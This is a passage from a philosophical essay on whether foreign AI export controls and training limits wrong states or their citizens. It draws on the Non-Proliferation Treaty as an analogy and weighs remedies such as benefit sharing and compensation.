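Premise 2 is too broad. If an American control only makes processors more expensive, the ministry has worse options but still chooses among them. It is different if the control leaves no workable option, or if the foreign government uses it to change the ministry's decision. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how a government could change another's decision by introducing controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offering to ease them in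 return for an agreement that mainly preserves its own lead.

The best support for premise 3 comes from cases in which people get what they want and still have a complaint. Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and that an outsider forces them to do what Renzo favours. The outsider still wrongs Renzo, because he has an interest in deciding together with his wife. Like Stilz, Renzo objects even to benevolent colonial rule.

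His example shows that a good result doesn't remove the complaint, but it doesn't show that the complaint is always serious. If the outsider had forced the couple to vaccinate a child who would otherwise have died of measles, few people would worry much about the interference. The case of the children saved from pneumonia raises the same doubt about how serious the complaint is, and this is a doubt about premise 4.

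Premise 4 can't be true of every restriction, so it needs testing case by case. An official who appeals to safety has to show that the danger is real, that the restriction reduces it, and that no gentler measure would do. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order of June 2026 was difficult to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability also makes it doubtful how much the order protected anyone. Gentler measures may exist. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be open to verification and independent audit. If so, an American company could sell processors to a Kenyan lab on condition that inspectors check how the lab uses them, and a flat ban would be harder to defend.

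In the chatbot case, the foreign government could instead have shown the ministry the test results and offered the service. A ministry that cared about its patients would probably have accepted. So the children's lives are an excellent reason for the ministry to choose the foreign service, but they don't justify blocking the computers before anyone had tried to persuade the ministry.

### Four combinations

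Whether a restriction wrongs a state is a separate question from whether it makes the citizens better off, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Citizens better off | Citizens worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **State wronged** | A foreign government blocks the sale of a health ministry's computers until the ministry accepts a foreign chatbot, which turns out to save lives | Washington promises India continued access to American AI models, then cuts it off without warning or good reason |
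| **State not wronged** | Kenya's parliament votes to join a training cap that gives Kenya a say in setting the limit, and the cap prevents attacks on hospitals | Kenya's government bans Chinese open-weight models in return for a cheap loan for its army, and farmers lose a free app |

All four cases are invented, but the promise to India has some basis in fact. Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* that, according to New Delhi, Washington had pledged after the June order that India's access to AI would continue. If Washington broke such a promise, it would wrong India, and showing this wouldn't require a theory of self-determination.

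The army loan is the reverse of the chatbot case. The Kenyan state has no complaint, because it agreed to the terms and got what it wanted. But the farmer near Kitale now has to pay for advice about her maize, and the loan does nothing for her. Her main complaint is against her own government. She may also have one against the foreign government if it knew that the deal would leave people like her worse off. Similarly, a man who buys a girl's bicycle from her uncle, knowing that the uncle will keep the money, can't defend himself by saying that her family agreed to the sale.

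Her government's consent may also be less free than it looks. If the foreign government had first cut off Kenya's chip supply and then offered to restore it as part of the deal, it would have used the tactic Dennis and colleagues describe. The Kenyan state, like the farmer, would then have a complaint.

### Whether the citizens are the ones wronged

One objection accepts that the foreign government acted wrongly in the chatbot case but denies that it wronged the state. On this view, it wronged the citizens, who lost control over their clinics even though their children became healthier. They are like the neighbour whose car somebody borrows without asking and returns with a full tank.

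The philosopher Michael Walzer, well known for defending states against intervention, wrote in *The Moral Standing of States* that his real subject was "not the state at all but the political community" that usually underlies it. Renzo thinks that colonial rule wrongs both the community and its members, but that the wrong to the community can be reduced to the wrong to its members.

The objection seems right about who ultimately matters. The best reply draws on the collective account, on which citizens hold the claim together and their government can press it for them. If each Kenyan had a separate claim over the clinics' software, one person could block any settlement. The argument's conclusion can therefore stand if "the state" means the citizens acting through their common institutions, though supporters of the corporate account would want a stronger conclusion.

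Renzo thinks that people who aren't committed to making decisions together with the rest of the community aren't members in the relevant sense and don't suffer this wrong. Oddly, this implies that a Kenyan who never took part in public life, and wouldn't mind if officials in London ran the country, would have no complaint about the chatbot. That may be acceptable for one person, but if most Kenyans felt as she did, it would be hard to say whom the foreign government had wronged.

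The objection also raises a doubt about whether the citizens are better off, because they have lost some self-rule, which may be part of what makes a life go well. But choosing the supplier of the clinics' software is a small part of self-rule, and it is hard to believe that losing that choice outweighs the lives of several hundred children.

### Paternalism towards states

Roughly, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's choices for that person's own good. *Paternalism at a Distance* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who thinks this is presumptively wrong because it denies a person's status "as a free and equal citizen". A foreign government that blocked the ministry's computers because it didn't trust the ministry to choose well would be acting paternalistically toward a parliament.

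*Paternalism at a Distance* is more tolerant, arguing that paternalism isn't inherently disrespectful and that it suits the relationship between a state and its citizens better than the one between close friends, provided that the government shows the right attitude. This defence is hard to extend to foreign governments. Kenyans affected by an American restriction can't vote out the government that imposed it, as citizens can when their own government makes them wear seat belts.

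Even opponents of paternalism usually allow for emergencies. John Stuart Mill thought it permissible to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. By the same reasoning, a foreign government might delay a shipment for a week if it discovered that the ministry's chatbot was recommending fatal doses. Once it had explained the problem, the decision would return to the ministry.

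A second objection to the five-step argument is that most AI restrictions aren't paternalistic. They are less like seat-belt laws, which protect the driver, than like speed limits, which mainly protect other people. According to an expert cited in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face chip curbs because they have acted as transshipment networks. Such curbs are meant to keep chips from Chinese labs, whatever Malaysians gain or lose. If those chips would seriously endanger other people, Malaysia's claim to run its own affairs may have to give way.

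The best reply is that protecting outsiders justifies only the restrictions needed to protect them. A Malaysian university that has never resold a processor could fairly ask why it should suffer for what smugglers did. If Washington can distinguish the university from smugglers with reasonable effort, it should let the university buy processors. If it can't, the restrictions may be justified, but the university still gives something up for other people's safety and has a good case for compensation.

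Officials may also switch between the two kinds of reason. When someone asks for evidence that a restriction protects outsiders, an official might answer that Kenyans will be better off anyway. If true, that would make the restriction less regrettable, but it would not be evidence of any danger to outsiders.

The line between paternalism and protecting others is harder to draw when the danger is to a state's own people. Suppose a government wants to buy an AI system to track its critics. If the state is separate from its citizens, blocking the sale protects other people from the state, so it isn't paternalistic. If the policy is the citizens' joint decision, blocking the sale may be paternalistic towards the majority that voted for the policy, but not towards the critics. Either way, the critics' safety seems a good enough reason to block the sale.

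### Governments without a claim

A third objection is that an unrepresentative government may have no claim that a restriction could infringe, in which case premise 1 doesn't apply to it. Renzo also holds that the duty to respect a group's decisions applies only if the group is reasonably just.

That is a good answer to a dictator who complains on his own behalf, but outsiders can still wrong the people he rules. Outsiders might be justified in refusing to sell chips to the general who seized power, for example, but they would need a further reason to cut off a university or a private clinic that he doesn't control.

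Another problem is who applies the test, since a government may find it convenient to call another unrepresentative. If the United States restricted chip exports to one dictatorship but exempted another that bought American weapons, it would be hard to believe that representation was its reason.

Outsiders can help to make a government unrepresentative. In 1926, Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities that he said would be close to the people. As Renzo notes, local authorities under this kind of colonial rule often answered mainly to the power that had appointed them. A ministry that could lose its AI models overnight might likewise give more weight to the supplier's government than to its own voters. The supplier's government could then hardly dismiss the ministry's complaints on the ground that the ministry doesn't represent anyone.

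### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a useful test of the argument because it openly treats states unequally for the sake of safety. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV gives them a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

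India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) and called the system a sort of "international nuclear apartheid". He asked why deterrence would work in the West but not in India, and he wanted either disarmament or equal security for everyone. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, replies that India was developing and building weapons while it criticised the system as discriminatory and proposed disarmament. This makes India look less principled, but it doesn't make the treaty's 1967 cut-off any fairer.

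For most countries, the five-step argument fails at premise 2, because they consented to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI*, 191 states have joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Some of the consent may have been reluctant. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes countries that planned to seek the bomb but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of nuclear technology and the fear of becoming a pariah. Singh complains that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 was forced on the world. But the original treaty left that decision to a majority of members, so every state that joined had at least accepted the procedure.

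India never accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and isn't bound by it, but the treaty still restricts what its members can sell to India. Members may not supply nuclear material to any state outside the original five nuclear powers unless safeguards cover it. India first tested a device in 1974, too late to be counted among the five, so it counts under the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, warned that requiring such safeguards for nuclear trade would affect India's case for nuclear electricity.

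An AI treaty could work similarly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal under which a state could be certified only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country that stayed out would be in much the same position as India.

Singh's complaint about the 1996 nuclear test ban is weaker. The treaty could not take effect unless India and 43 other countries joined, and he thought this clause imposed an obligation on India even though it had refused. The clause did put pressure on India, but it also gave India a veto, which is more say than Kenya has ever had over a chip control.

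If the Non-Proliferation Treaty did infringe India's claim, the remaining question is whether it made people safe enough to justify that. Of 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, six link the treaty to less proliferation, and seven report mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty in isolating the treaty's effect is that countries with no interest in the bomb readily join, so members would probably seek it less often even if the treaty did nothing.

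The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this by comparing members with non-members that were otherwise similar, including in how likely they had been to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. If those chances stayed the same for a decade, about half of non-members would pursue the bomb at some point, but only about one in nine members. Countries hide their nuclear ambitions, so the comparison may have missed something important. Still, CSIS considers it the most credible statistical answer so far. (CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.)

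This is fairly good evidence that the treaty protects people everywhere, and it probably justifies limiting nuclear trade with India, but it doesn't justify letting the five nuclear powers keep their weapons forever. The other members accepted an unequal treaty partly in return for progress on disarmament and a share of peaceful technology. Singh saw no sign of decisive progress on disarmament, and IDSA suggested that the nuclear powers weren't complying with Article IV. If Singh and IDSA are right, the members that kept their side of the bargain have the strongest complaint. Some of them might also resent the civil nuclear agreement between the United States and India, which Congress approved in 2008 (Stimson Center, 2018), because India got it without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

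### Where AI differs

A country can use nuclear technology to treat cancer and generate electricity without building a bomb, and inspectors can keep track of its uranium. The peaceful and dangerous uses of a frontier model are much harder to separate, because the same weights might tutor a pupil and help someone attack a bank. A promise like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be riskier to keep for AI, unless foreigners could use the models only on the supplier's servers.

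Access of that kind is easy to withdraw. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, compares American AI exports with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology under American oversight. It complains that the United States only leased out its expertise, "with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". That description may fit AI even better, because a country that loses access to a model on a foreign server is left with nothing, while one that quarrels with the supplier of its reactor still has the reactor, although it may have trouble getting fuel.

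The treaty's cut-off date is also fixed, while a limit on AI training would affect more countries over time. If chips keep getting cheaper, a Kenyan university could in ten years afford a training run that only a few companies can afford today. Kenya might therefore accept a limit that doesn't restrict it now and regret it later, which is a good reason to insist on regular votes.

Far fewer countries have also consented to AI restrictions than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country chose to join. The United States didn't ask most countries about its chip controls. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN study of seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with about 9% of the world's people, were parties to all seven, while 118 countries were parties to none.

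### Remedies for states and for people

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways for countries and companies to share the benefits of AI across borders: sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, or the money AI earns. They also suggest "Sharing Governance", which means giving people in developing countries a voice in the agreements that shape AI. The suitable remedy among these depends on who has the complaint and what it is about.

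If a state had no say in a rule, giving its citizens more chatbots doesn't resolve that complaint. The most direct remedy is a vote, which would work well for a training cap because somebody has to decide when to change the limit. The United States is very unlikely to let Kenya vote on American export controls, and a vote would be too slow in an emergency. But the United States could at least give Kenya written reasons and a chance to reply, and set a date on which the control expires unless officials can justify it again.

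Paying the government makes sense if it has lost something money can replace, such as tax revenue from a data center. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares or shares based on population. A fund that gave India and Malawi $5 billion each would provide about $3.50 per Indian and more than $200 per Malawian. If it divided the same $10 billion by population, Malawi would get about $150 million. Equal shares might be a suitable remedy for failing to treat two states as equals, but shares based on population make more sense as compensation for what their people have lost, at least if everyone lost about the same amount.

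A government may also waste the money or keep it. Cash transfers to individuals avoid this problem, but Dennis and colleagues note that people could object to outsiders deciding how to allocate resources within a country. The objection is especially awkward here because the transfers are meant to remedy a complaint that outsiders made the country's decisions. As a compromise, the country's parliament could choose how to distribute the money, and independent auditors could check that it reaches people.

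For individuals who have lost a service, the natural remedy is another service, if they can use it. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, so a year came to at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues. Making it free would have removed that barrier, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology often has advantages over money as help, since aid tends to come with conditions and distortions. Dennis and colleagues point out that people can spend money on whatever they need most, and a village without electricity probably has more urgent needs than a chatbot.

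A remedy that the giver can withdraw could leave a country more vulnerable than before. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could break their promises after others had planned around them, or threaten to cut off access unless other countries adopt the policies they want. The record on past promises of aid isn't encouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, also warn that current trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits. A country that relied on a foreign model would be safer if a neutral body held a copy of the weights and could release it when the supplier withdrew. Some models may be too dangerous to release this way, and for those a long notice period would be the next best option.

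In the chatbot case, the ministry should be able to choose again, either by receiving the computers or through a contract it can leave. It might well stay with the foreign service, which saves lives. In the army loan case, paying the Kenyan government would reward the party that agreed to the deal. The farmer near Kitale needs a free app again, and her government should provide it. If it won't, the foreign government that offered the loan should pay for one, as long as it knew what people like her would lose under the deal.
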